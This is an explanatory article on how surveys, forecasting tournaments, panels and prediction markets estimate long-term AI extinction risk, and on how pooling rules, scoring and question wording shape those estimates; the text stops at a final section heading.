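# Crowd forecasts and polls on long-term AI risk: how they are combined and what distorts them

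## What a crowd estimate of AI risk is and where it comes from

A crowd estimate is a number that combines many people's separate judgements on one question. Since 2016, researchers have asked several kinds of crowds how likely advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause human extinction or something nearly as bad. Nobody can calculate this probability from past frequencies because no such event has happened, so researchers ask people for their own probabilities. They then combine the answers into an aggregate, a single number or distribution that represents the whole group. The usual aggregate is the median, the middle answer when all the answers are sorted by size.

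The aggregates differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Two organisations produced most of the figures in the table below. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It announced the 2024 results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, gives the extinction figures. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022. It also runs a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose latest risk estimates are in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

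FRI and Rose Hadshar published the tournament's AI forecasts next to an older figure from Metaculus, a website where anyone can register and forecast. The last row comes from a poll of the audience at a Harvard event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that poll and also gives the 2023 ESPAI figures.

| Answers collected | Group | Number of answers | Outcome and horizon | Estimate | Reported by |
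|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | ESPAI: authors at leading AI venues | 1,321 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment; no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
| December 2024 | ESPAI: the same kind of author | Under 1,489 (the total for three wordings) | As above | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Portfolio |
| June–October 2022 | XPT: AI experts | 29 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive; by 2100 | Median 3% | Hadshar |
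| June–October 2022 | XPT: superforecasters | 88 | As above | Median 0.38% | Hadshar |
| Undated | Metaculus users | — | Extinction through AI; by 2100 | 1.9% | Hadshar |
| May–June 2026 | LEAP: AI experts | — | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years; by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Published 2026 | Audience at a Harvard event | — | The ESPAI outcome, slightly reworded | Mean 50.5%, median between 40% and 60% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |

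The difference between the two XPT rows comes closest to a pure disagreement between people, because both groups answered the same question in the same months. The experts' median was about eight times that of the superforecasters, who are people with strong records on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially change either group's forecasts.

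The ESPAI rows are comparable with each other but not with the XPT. AI Impacts set no date for the ESPAI outcome, which includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. The outcome in FRI's XPT question was a world population below 5,000 by 2100. A researcher could therefore give 10% to the ESPAI question and 1% to FRI's without contradiction.

LEAP's row uses a much lower threshold for harm, and estimates depend heavily on that threshold. When FRI asked the XPT forecasters about the death of more than 10% of humanity instead of near-total extinction, the experts' median for 2100 was 12% rather than 3%, and the superforecasters' was 2.13% rather than 0.38%. In 2026, the median expert on FRI's LEAP panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The word "catastrophic" in a headline doesn't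 indicate which threshold was used. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 272 experts rated 24 risks, gives a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as examples of a catastrophic outcome. The experts put the chance of such an outcome above 10% for 18 of the risks in 2025–2030 alone.

The LEAP figures are also conditional. The 10% applies only to a world where, by 2030, AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks, so anyone who thinks that world unlikely should have a lower overall estimate. After the XPT, FRI also asked participants for a conditional estimate, supposing that artificial general intelligence (roughly, cheap AI that can fully replace human labour) had arrived by 2070. Among the 78 superforecasters who replied, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%.

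Matching numbers can also mislead. The median was 10% among both the ESPAI respondents in 2024 and the LEAP experts in the rapid scenario, but the two groups were estimating different outcomes over different periods. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put ESPAI's question to 241 language models from 33 developers and also found a median of 10%. The middle 90% of the models' estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower spread than among human researchers. The models' agreement is weak support for the 10% figure because they learned from heavily overlapping text, some of which probably reported the earlier surveys.

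### How organisers collect the answers

In a one-off expert survey, the organiser chooses a group of experts and invites them to answer. For ESPAI 2024, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal), and about a tenth replied. In the 2023 round, the reward was a gift card or a donation (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). Such a payment encourages participation but not accuracy, since a careless respondent earns as much as a careful one. Respondents answer alone, without seeing what others wrote. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the methods, credits surveys with drawing on people who know the technology at first hand and with letting an organiser who repeats a question see how opinion shifts after a big event. A Delphi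 study runs a survey over several rounds, in which participants answer, see a summary of the group's answers, and may then revise their own. The 272-expert risk study had three such rounds.

A forecasting tournament requires far more work from each person. For the XPT, FRI recruited 169 forecasters, experts and superforecasters in roughly equal numbers, who worked from June to October 2022. The call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, described questions with horizons of under three years, ten years, and thirty years or more. The tournament had four stages. Participants worked in teams, read and argued with one another's forecasts, and wrote up each team's main arguments. FRI paid prizes for good written reasoning. For dates after 2030, where it could not wait for outcomes, it rewarded people for correctly predicting the other participants' forecasts,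 a method called reciprocal scoring.

A standing panel is a group of people who are surveyed repeatedly. Since 2025, FRI has run themed waves of questions with LEAP, a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Wave 8 closed on 11 May 2026 and Wave 9, on major risks, opened eight days later. Because the membership is fairly stable, a change in the results between waves is more likely to come from people changing their minds than from different people responding, a recurring concern with ESPAI. FRI publishes the results of each wave, so panelists can look up the earlier medians before they answer again.

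On Metaculus, the organiser posts a question but does not choose who answers it. Anyone with an account can enter a probability and change it whenever they like. The site displays a running community forecast, which most users can see before they enter their own. Forecasters mainly earn points and a public record, though some tournaments also offer prize money. The same aggregate may include one forecast that someone spent a month on and another that took a minute.

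Prediction markets replace the stated probability with a price. A trader buys a contract that pays, say, $1 if an event happens, and if it trades at 30 cents, observers read that as roughly a 30% chance. Everyone sees the price, and traders are rewarded with profit, in real money on Polymarket and play money on Manifold. This works tolerably for an election but not for extinction by 2100, because no one would be alive to collect the winnings. A bet on survival ties up money for 74 years. To a trader who is certain that humanity will survive and who could earn 4% a year elsewhere, a promise of $1 in 2100 is worth between 5 and 6 cents today. An observer couldn't learn much about the risk from either price. Markets and open platforms are more useful as sources of questions that will be answered soon. Epoch AI, a research institute, lists Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket among the question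 sources for ForecastBench, FRI's test of how well AI systems forecast.

Forum polls are the cheapest to run. Someone adds a question to a post on a site such as LessWrong, and any reader can click an answer, for no reward and often with the tally visible. The Harvard audience poll is similar. Its 50.5% is far higher than the researchers' 16.2%, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* offers several explanations unrelated to what the audience knew. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on AI risk. The organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question and asked people to pick a range, whereas AI Impacts had asked for a number. More than two years of AI progress separated the two sets of answers.

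### Resolution and scoring

A forecasting question is resolved when an observed outcome settles it under rules the organiser fixed beforehand. These rules can lead to results that a casual reader would not expect. In Wave 9 of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic. FRI did not count this because Anthropic had already released both models, and the rule required a restriction on the release itself.

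A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance will happen. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a single forecast of 10% is neither calibrated nor uncalibrated.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecaster's probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of ten events and one of them happens, her squared error is 0.81 on that event and 0.01 on each of the other nine, so her Brier score is 0.90 ÷ 10, or 0.09. Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25, and someone who gave 90% to the event that happened and 1% to the rest would score about 0.001. The forecaster who said 10% throughout was perfectly calibrated, but her score is worse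 than the last forecaster's because she could not tell the ten events apart. FRI now also publishes a Brier Index, which, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains, converts the score to a scale where perfect foresight scores 100% and always answering 50% scores 50%. The ranking of forecasters stays the same.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes q and states p, her expected score is

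q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term on the right depends on what she says, and it is smallest when p equals q. Many reasonable-looking rules don't reward honest answers in this way. If the organiser penalised her by the absolute difference between probability and outcome, someone who believes 10% would expect a penalty of 0.1 + 0.8p and would do best to answer zero. Such a rule would ruin forecasts of small risks, because it rewards everyone who believes a risk is small for reporting that it is zero.

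### What makes a question hard to test

These methods work poorly for questions about AI extinction for several reasons, the most obvious being how far off the outcomes are. An XPT participant who was 40 in 2022 would be 118 when the 2100 questions can be resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives known outcomes for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, all short-range ones on topics such as AI benchmarks and renewable energy. LEAP also includes short-range questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel forecasts the length of software task that AI will complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, which anyone can check in January 2027. It is hard to judge how well a good record on such questions predicts accuracy on questions about 2100.

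A vague outcome is hard to judge even when the date is near. Two honest judges could disagree for years about whether "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" had occurred, and no one can observe permanence on a given day. FRI's threshold of 5,000 survivors is arbitrary, but a judge could apply it. A question can also leave the judgment to a future panel. For one LEAP question about the pace of AI progress, FRI asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would later say that a "rapid" scenario best matched reality. The average expert's answer for 2030 was 23%. FRI at first reported this predicted share of panelists as if it were the probability of rapid progress, and later corrected the error, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

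Forecasts of human extinction by 2100 can also be scored against only one outcome. If humanity survives, the XPT experts' 3% would get a Brier score of 0.0009 and the superforecasters' 0.38% would get 0.00001. Both scores are nearly perfect and the difference between them is trivial, although the two forecasts might justify very different policies. Learning which group was calibrated would require thousands of comparable worlds.

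Extinction adds a problem that waiting longer cannot solve. If it happened, nobody would be left to score the forecasts, so a judge can only ever resolve the question as "no". The term for the event happening therefore drops out of the formula above, leaving an expected penalty of (1 − q)p², which is smallest at p = 0 whatever the forecaster believes. This means the scoring rule is no longer proper for this question, and a forecaster who cares only about her score should report zero risk.

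## Combining individual estimates into one number

A pooling rule is the formula that combines individual estimates into one number. The choice of rule matters because common rules, applied to the same answers, can give results that differ by a factor of almost twenty. Researchers can't choose a rule for extinction forecasts by checking which one does best, since outcomes can't settle which of those forecasts were good. They have to rely on arguments about what the estimates mean and on tests with questions that do get answered.

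### Four rules and one set of answers

Suppose five people put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%.

The arithmetic mean of the five estimates is their sum, 66.1%, divided by 5, or 13.2%. The 50% estimate contributes 10 of those 13.2 percentage points. The median is 5%.

The geometric mean of odds takes more steps. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, p ÷ (1 − p), so a probability of 50% means odds of 1, and 10% means odds of 1/9. To pool n people's odds, multiply them together and take the nth root:

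G = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

The pooled probability is then G ÷ (1 + G). In the example, G is about 0.036, so the pooled probability is about 3.5%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds (log-odds) and converting back to a probability gives the same result.

Extremizing means multiplying the pooled log-odds by a factor d greater than 1, which is the same as raising G to the power d. This moves the aggregate further from 50%. With d = 1.5, the 3.5% becomes about 0.7%.

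Now let the most optimistic of the five change their answer, first to one in a million and then to exactly zero.

| Pooling rule | Lowest answer 0.1% | Lowest answer one in a million | Lowest answer 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 13.2% | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.5% | 0.9% | 0% |
| The same, extremized with d = 1.5 | 0.7% | 0.09% | 0% |

The mean hardly moves because 0.1% was already close to zero. On the log-odds scale, however, the step from 0.1% to one in a million is about as large as the step from 50% to 0.1%. Zero is infinitely far down that scale, so a single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean zero unless one of the other four people answers 100%. In that case the geometric mean is undefined.

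The mean is far more sensitive to high answers than the other two methods are. If the 50% answer rose to 99%, the mean would rise to 23% and the geometric mean of odds to 8.2%, while the median would stay at 5%.

### What each rule assumes

The simplest argument for the arithmetic mean assumes that one of the five people is right and nobody knows which. Each then has a one-in-five chance of being right, so the combined probability is the average of their estimates, 13.2%. This assumption fits estimates from rival models, where accepting one means rejecting the others. It fits less well when people have already considered one another's arguments, because someone who still says 5% has already allowed for some chance that the pessimist is right.

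The premise also fits cases where somebody may have made a mistake. If one engineer gives a bridge a 50% chance of collapsing tonight and another gives it one in a trillion, the geometric mean of odds is one in a million, which makes the bridge seem safe to drive across. The mean is 25%. Most drivers would want the mean, because an engineer can be very confident and still be wrong. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post that argues for the mean, gives a milder example in which one expert says 10%, another says 1%, and the listener can't tell whom to trust. The mean of those two is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%.

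Averages also add up to 100% when each person's answers do, whereas medians may not. Suppose three people divide 100% among slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and answer 70/20/10, 20/70/10 and 10/20/70. The medians for the three scenarios are 20%, 20% and 10%, which total only 50%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports averages for LEAP's questions of this kind for this reason, although it uses medians for most other questions.

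The argument for the geometric mean of odds rests on treating each estimate as a person's overall reading of the evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, a new piece of evidence multiplies a person's odds by some factor. Suppose all five people agree that a discovery should multiply the odds of catastrophe by ten. The geometric mean gives 26% whether they revise their estimates before an analyst pools them or the analyst pools first and then revises the aggregate. The arithmetic mean gives 38% if they revise first and 60% if the analyst pools first. Statisticians call the geometric mean's property external Bayesianity, which means that the group revises its view as one consistent person would.

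Defenders of the mean can reasonably reply that the discovery also bears on who was right, because the pessimist found it less surprising than the optimists did. If the analyst reweights the five people by how probable each had considered the discovery, the mean of their revised estimates is also 60%, the same as when the analyst averages first and then updates. Keeping the weights equal, as the plain geometric mean requires, ignores that information. External Bayesianity is therefore an advantage only if the analyst has decided not to learn anything about the forecasters from new evidence.

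The other premise behind the geometric mean is that extreme numbers carry information. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, compares a pair of estimates of 1% and 10% with a pair of 0.1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%. The larger drop is an improvement if the person who said 0.1% had good reason to go ten times lower, but a defect if they only meant "very unlikely". It isn't obvious how a survey respondent could tell a 0.1% risk of extinction from a 0.01% one.

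Using the median avoids having to judge whether extreme answers are wise or nonsensical. In the example, the two lowest answers could be anything below 5% without changing the median. *Metaculus and medians* notes that a median keeps out absurd answers, including careless ones, but gives an expert who knows that the crowd is badly wrong no more influence than someone guessing. The median summarizes opinion well because at least half the group answered at or below it and at least half answered at or above it. Using it as a prediction also requires assuming that an answer's distance from the middle carries little information.

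A single number can describe a typical respondent's view or inform a decision about the risk, and reports of survey results often don't distinguish these uses. The 2023 ESPAI respondents gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for extinction or similar disempowerment. A journalist describing a typical researcher's view should use the median. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention has some reason to prefer the mean, but only if it thinks the researchers with high estimates are about as likely to be right as the others.

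### When extremizing makes sense

Extremizing assumes that forecasters have different information. Suppose two people begin at 50% and each finds one piece of evidence that favours an event by four to one. Both now say 80%. If they found the same piece, their combined estimate should stay at 80%. If they found separate and independent pieces, the combined odds should be 4 × 4 = 16 to one, or 94%. Multiplying the pooled log-odds by 2 gives that figure. The right factor therefore depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps, which can't be determined from their estimates alone.

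The example also began at 50%, and extinction forecasts have no such natural starting point. In MetaculR, a software package for Metaculus data, users can extremize away from another baseline, and "classical extremizing" is the name for the version with 50%. If L is the pooled log-odds and b is the log-odds of the baseline, the adjusted value is

b + d(L − b)

For the five estimates, with d = 1.5, extremizing lowers the aggregate from 3.5% to 0.7% if the baseline is 50%, and to 2.0% if the baseline is 10%. With a baseline of 1%, the aggregate rises to 6.3%, because the forecasters have on average found reasons to be more worried than the baseline implies. Someone who extremizes a forecast of AI extinction in the usual way assumes, perhaps without noticing, that the forecasters started from even odds of catastrophe and then found evidence against it.

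### Tests on resolved questions

In *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model*, Ville Satopää and colleagues (2014) pooled forecasts from 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The extremized geometric mean of odds had the best Brier score, and the geometric mean beat both the mean and the median even without extremizing. The best extremizing factor was between about 1.2 and 3.9, a wide range that the researchers found after the outcomes were known.

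An analysis of 847 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus gave the same ranking of the three rules, with smaller gaps between them. The Brier scores were 0.130 for the geometric mean of odds, 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the scores to 0.116, 0.121 and 0.122, so the weighting made more difference than the choice of rule.

The evidence on extremizing was mixed. A factor of 2.5 improved the weighted Brier score slightly, from 0.116 to 0.115, but worsened the logarithmic score from 0.370 to 0.386. The logarithmic score is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and it penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecast of 1% for an event that then happens scores 4.6, against 0.98 on the Brier score. A factor of 1.5 did better than no extremizing on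 recent questions, but it was again chosen in hindsight. When the analysts instead took the factor that had worked best on the previous 100 questions and applied it to the next ones, the results over about 200 questions were almost the same as those of the plain geometric mean or the median.

One likely explanation is that Metaculus users used to be too underconfident. By the platform's own measure, they were 22% underconfident before 2020 and only about 4% afterward. Extremizing corrects underconfidence, whatever its cause, so it helps less once forecasters have corrected it themselves, and it could do harm if they have become overconfident.

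The results on extremizing hardly apply to a 1% or 0.1% risk of extinction. *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?* mentions that users at the time could enter forecasts only in steps of one percentage point and no higher than 99%. The data behind such tests therefore can't contain an answer of one in a million, the kind of answer on which the rules disagree most. In an experiment by David Seaver (1978), eleven groups of four people answered 100 trivia questions, and the mean and the geometric mean of odds did about equally well. But the estimates ran only from 5% to 95%, a range in which the two rules usually give similar results.

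Errors in forecasting small risks, such as those in the XPT, also barely affect Brier scores. If a type of event happens 1% of the time, someone who always says 3.5% has an expected score only 0.0006 worse than someone who says 1%. The gap in scores between the median and the geometric mean in the Metaculus test was several times larger.

Extremizing also has much less private evidence to recover from estimates of AI risk. People making these estimates have often read the same arguments and disagree about how much to believe them, whereas people forecasting an election or a ceasefire may each have noticed different news. The tests do give a modest reason to prefer the geometric mean of odds for ordinary probabilities, provided nobody has answered zero, but no good reason to extremize 3.5% to 0.7%.

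### Pooling forecasts of dates

Many AI surveys ask when something will happen. A full answer would be a curve showing how the probability rises year by year, but AI Impacts asks ESPAI respondents for only three points on it. Half the respondents give the probability that a milestone will arrive within each of three fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half give the number of years until the probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%.

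For the 2023 round, AI Impacts fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve with two adjustable parameters, to each person's three points. It then took the arithmetic mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. Averaging the years at each probability instead would let a few enormous answers swamp the rest. For example, when respondents gave the number of years until a 50% chance of full automation of labour, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000.

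A gamma curve has two parameters, so it generally can't pass through all three of a respondent's points. Adamczewski found one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years but whose fitted curve gave 99.98%, which is several hundred times higher in odds. This is partly because the fitting method minimises squared differences in probability, so it treats the error between 90% and 99.98% as no worse than one of the same size near 50%. When he replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, the aggregate barely changed, presumably because most of the original fits were tolerable.

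His other changes had larger effects. He took the median probability for each year instead of the mean. He also combined two questions that AI Impacts reports separately, one about machines doing every task (HLMI) and one about machines doing every occupation (full automation of labour). The table shows when the aggregate probability reaches each level.

| Question and method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
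| Every task; gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation; gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined; flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The first two rows are his rerun of the older method, which is why the middle figure for occupations is 2110 rather than AI Impacts' published 2116. The year 2843 is so late because the method averages respondents' probabilities. If a quarter of respondents put the probability near zero for centuries, the mean can't pass 75% until their curves start to rise, however sure everyone else is. The median avoids this problem because it passes 75% once half the respondents do. The median is lower than the mean in early years and higher in later ones, so it produces a narrower and more confident forecast.

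Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median, which gives the narrower forecast, is an improvement. He chose it mainly for convenience, because the median of the probabilities and the median of the years give the same curve. He could not use the geometric mean of odds directly because many respondents had answered exactly 0% or 100%. Capping extreme answers avoids this problem, but the result then depends largely on the cap. When he capped answers at 10% and 90%, the geometric mean came out close to the ordinary mean. He thought that cap was too severe because respondents had been asked for their 10% and 90% years.

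The two questions are combined partly because of how people use the results. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so the answers should be close, but the published figures were 69 years apart. Among 20 papers citing the survey, Adamczewski found seven that quoted either date, and six of those gave only the earlier one. A single figure removes that choice but doesn't resolve the contradiction. The year 2073 is a compromise between two sets of answers that can't easily both be right, and he claims only moderate confidence in combining them. He recommends quoting two points, 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, so that readers don't mistake the middle year for a prediction.

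### Metaculus's median and its discontinued rival

Forecasts on Metaculus go stale, a problem that a one-off survey doesn't have. Its headline figure, the Community Prediction, is therefore a median that gives newer forecasts more weight. The formula behind the older tests numbers the forecasts from the oldest (n = 1) to the newest and weights each in proportion to e^√n. With 100 forecasters, the newest forecast counts about 19 times as much as the fiftieth.

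The order of the answers can therefore matter as much as their values. In the example, the weighted median would be 10% if the five people had answered in ascending order, with the 50% last, and 1% if they had answered in descending order, with the 0.1% last.

The method has stayed broadly the same. In October 2025 Metaculus described the Community Prediction as a median weighted by recency, with forecasts by bots left out unless a user chose to include them. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, on the site in June 2026, uses the looser phrase "robust time-weighted aggregation". Users who haven't changed their minds can press a button to enter the same number again. Metaculus' *Now you can reaffirm your predictions* says this should improve the aggregate, because an old forecast otherwise loses influence even if the forecaster still stands by it. Weighting by recency makes sense for a question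 about next month's election, but on a question about 2100 the newest forecaster may know nothing that the first didn't.

Until November 2024 the site maintained a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to users with better records and extremized the result. On questions that resolved in 2021 the two were practically tied, with Brier scores of 0.107 for the Metaculus Prediction and 0.108 for the Community Prediction. The gap was wider on AI questions (0.168 against 0.237 in March 2023), but those scores came from only a few dozen questions.

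The Community Prediction and the Metaculus Prediction differed widely on the probability that the world's population will fall by more than 95% by 2100. Calculated from the Ragnarök series, a set of linked questions on Metaculus, the probability was 12.16% using the Community Prediction and 3.66% using the Metaculus Prediction, though both aggregates drew on the same users' forecasts. Linked questions widen such gaps because errors multiply. If the final figure is the product of two probabilities, a 1.8-fold difference in each makes the results differ more than threefold. Neither aggregate's record on short-range questions is enough to establish which figure to believe, and anyone who quotes "the Metaculus forecast" for such a question should say which aggregate they mean.

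### Disagreement and uncertainty

Averaging forecasters' probabilities does not show whether they disagree with each other or are each uncertain. If half of a group is sure that some AI milestone will arrive in 2035 and the other half is sure that it will arrive in 2095, the averaged curve is the same as for a group whose members all think the two dates equally likely.

When each person supplies a range or a curve, statisticians can separate uncertainty within people from disagreement between them. The variance of the pooled distribution (a measure of its spread) is the average of the individual variances, which reflects uncertainty, plus the variance of the individual means, which reflects disagreement. The spread is all disagreement when people are certain of different values, and all uncertainty when their distributions have the same mean.

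LEAP's experts are about halfway between these extremes. On questions about quantities, the Forecasting Research Institute asks panelists for low, middle and high forecasts. The low forecast is the figure that a panelist thinks the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below. Murphy and colleagues combined the answers into pooled distributions. Across all the questions that allowed people to express uncertainty, they attributed 49% of the total variation to individual forecasters' own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between forecasters.

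A median doesn't show how widely individual estimates vary. The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%.

The half-and-half split doesn't apply to a question such as extinction by 2100, where each person gives a single probability, but a version of the same calculation works for yes-or-no events. If p̄ is the mean estimate, the total variance is p̄(1 − p̄), and the part due to disagreement is the variance of the estimates. For the five estimates in the example, disagreement accounts for about 31% of the total, nearly all of it from the person who said 50%.

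Published graphs can make disagreement look smaller than it is. Earlier ESPAI graphs had a shaded band around the average curve showing the 95% confidence interval for the mean. That band is narrow because there are so many respondents, and a casual reader could mistake it for the range of expert opinion. Adamczewski drew a band containing 95% of the individual curves and found that it covered almost the whole graph. He shows the middle half of the responses instead. For automation by 2048, that half runs from a 1% chance to a 60% chance. Some of this spread comes from the questions, because respondents gave very different answers depending on whether they were asked about tasks or occupations, and about years or probabilities.

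## How wording and answer format change the estimate

Pooling rules combine the answers an organiser has collected, and those answers depend heavily on how the organiser asked. Changing the question, for example by adding "within the next 100 years", changes what people are estimating, so a careful respondent may well answer differently. If only the format changes, such as from "1 in X" to a percentage, someone with a firm opinion should give an equivalent answer. A larger sample reduces sampling error, the chance variation that comes from asking one set of people rather than another, but it does not reduce the effects of wording and format.

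The best evidence comes from ESPAI, because AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to different versions of a question. The groups differ only by chance, so if their answers differ by more than chance can explain, the difference must come from how the question was asked.

### Every task or every occupation

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in terms of every task and full automation of labour in terms of every occupation, but the definitions are otherwise similar. Both require unaided machines to do the work better and more cheaply than humans, and for both, respondents are told to consider feasibility rather than adoption. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the dates forecast in the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and Portfolio gives those for 2024.

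| ESPAI round | 50% chance of automating every task | 50% chance of automating every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The size of the gap is puzzling, and so is the later date for occupations, since machines that can do every task should already be able to do every occupation.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts for tasks and occupations differ, but they list several differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". This assumption seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. In Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 data, the aggregate forecast for tasks reached 50% in 2047, while the one for occupations had reached only 20% by 2051. If the assumption were the only difference, respondents would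 have to put the chance of a disruption that blocks automation at 60% or more.

The order of the questions may also matter. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expect to be among the last automated. Thinking about hard cases could lead them to give later dates. After testing the questions, Grace and colleagues also suspect that some people associate occupations, but not tasks, with physical work, or answer about adoption rather than feasibility despite the instructions. AI Impacts could separate some of these explanations by giving a random half of respondents the instruction about disruption, or the questions about particular jobs.

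Both dates moved earlier in each round, so the trend doesn't depend on the wording, but the dates themselves do. The 69-year gap between the two dates in 2023 is about five times the 13-year shift in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023, a shift that attracted much more attention.

### Three questions about extinction

In 2023 AI Impacts divided its respondents at random among three questions about extinction, and nobody saw more than one of them.

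| Wording | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances causing the same outcome "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

Loss of control is only one way that AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the group asked the narrower question gave higher estimates. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves.

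The 3.2-point gap between the first two means is unlikely to be due to chance. It is about 2.7 times its standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred such comparisons. AI Impacts found the same pattern in 2022, with medians of 5% and 10% and means of 15.7% and 20.5%. The "100 years" version gave a mean only 1.8 points below that of the general question, which could be chance.

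One possible reason is that naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. Another is that some respondents read the control question as asking how likely extinction is if humans can't control advanced AI. A higher answer to that question would be reasonable.

The median doubled from 5% to 10%, which makes the effect of wording look larger than it was. Across the three wordings, the share of respondents who gave an estimate of at least 10% ranged from 41.2% to 51.4%. Because people favour round numbers, the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half the group says 10% or more, so a small change in that share can double the median.

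Nearly all respondents also answered a fourth question, in which they assumed that HLMI would exist and divided 100% among several kinds of long-run outcome. They gave "extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction as the example, a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. These estimates might be expected to be higher than those from the other questions, rather than lower, because the category is at least as broad and respondents were assuming HLMI. Perhaps people give a disaster less probability when they also have to assign probability to good outcomes.

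In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace argues that the main finding is robust because all four questions produced medians of 5% or 10%. That is fair for the medians, but the means ranged from 9% to 19.4%. A government that based its decisions on the mean could therefore get an estimate about twice as high under one wording as under another.

Grace also accepts that the answers don't show how much probability respondents give to literal extinction rather than to severe disempowerment or something similar. Some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments. News coverage often left out this distinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a series of headlines about a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

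Comparisons over time are safer when the wording stays the same. The general question's median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the control question's median was already 10% in 2023, so comparing that with the 2024 general question would show no change. For 2024, Portfolio also reports a mean of 18.2% for the three wordings combined, with 51% of respondents giving at least 10% and 26% giving at least 25%. Combining the wordings increases the sample, but the results mix answers to different questions.

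Wording doesn't always matter this much. AI Impacts also tested two definitions of AI safety research, one with an extra example about reducing bias, and found no significant difference in how much priority 1,329 researchers thought society should give such research. This was a familiar kind of opinion question with a short list of answers, so it may be easier to answer consistently than a question about the probability of an unprecedented event.

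### The same event in another format

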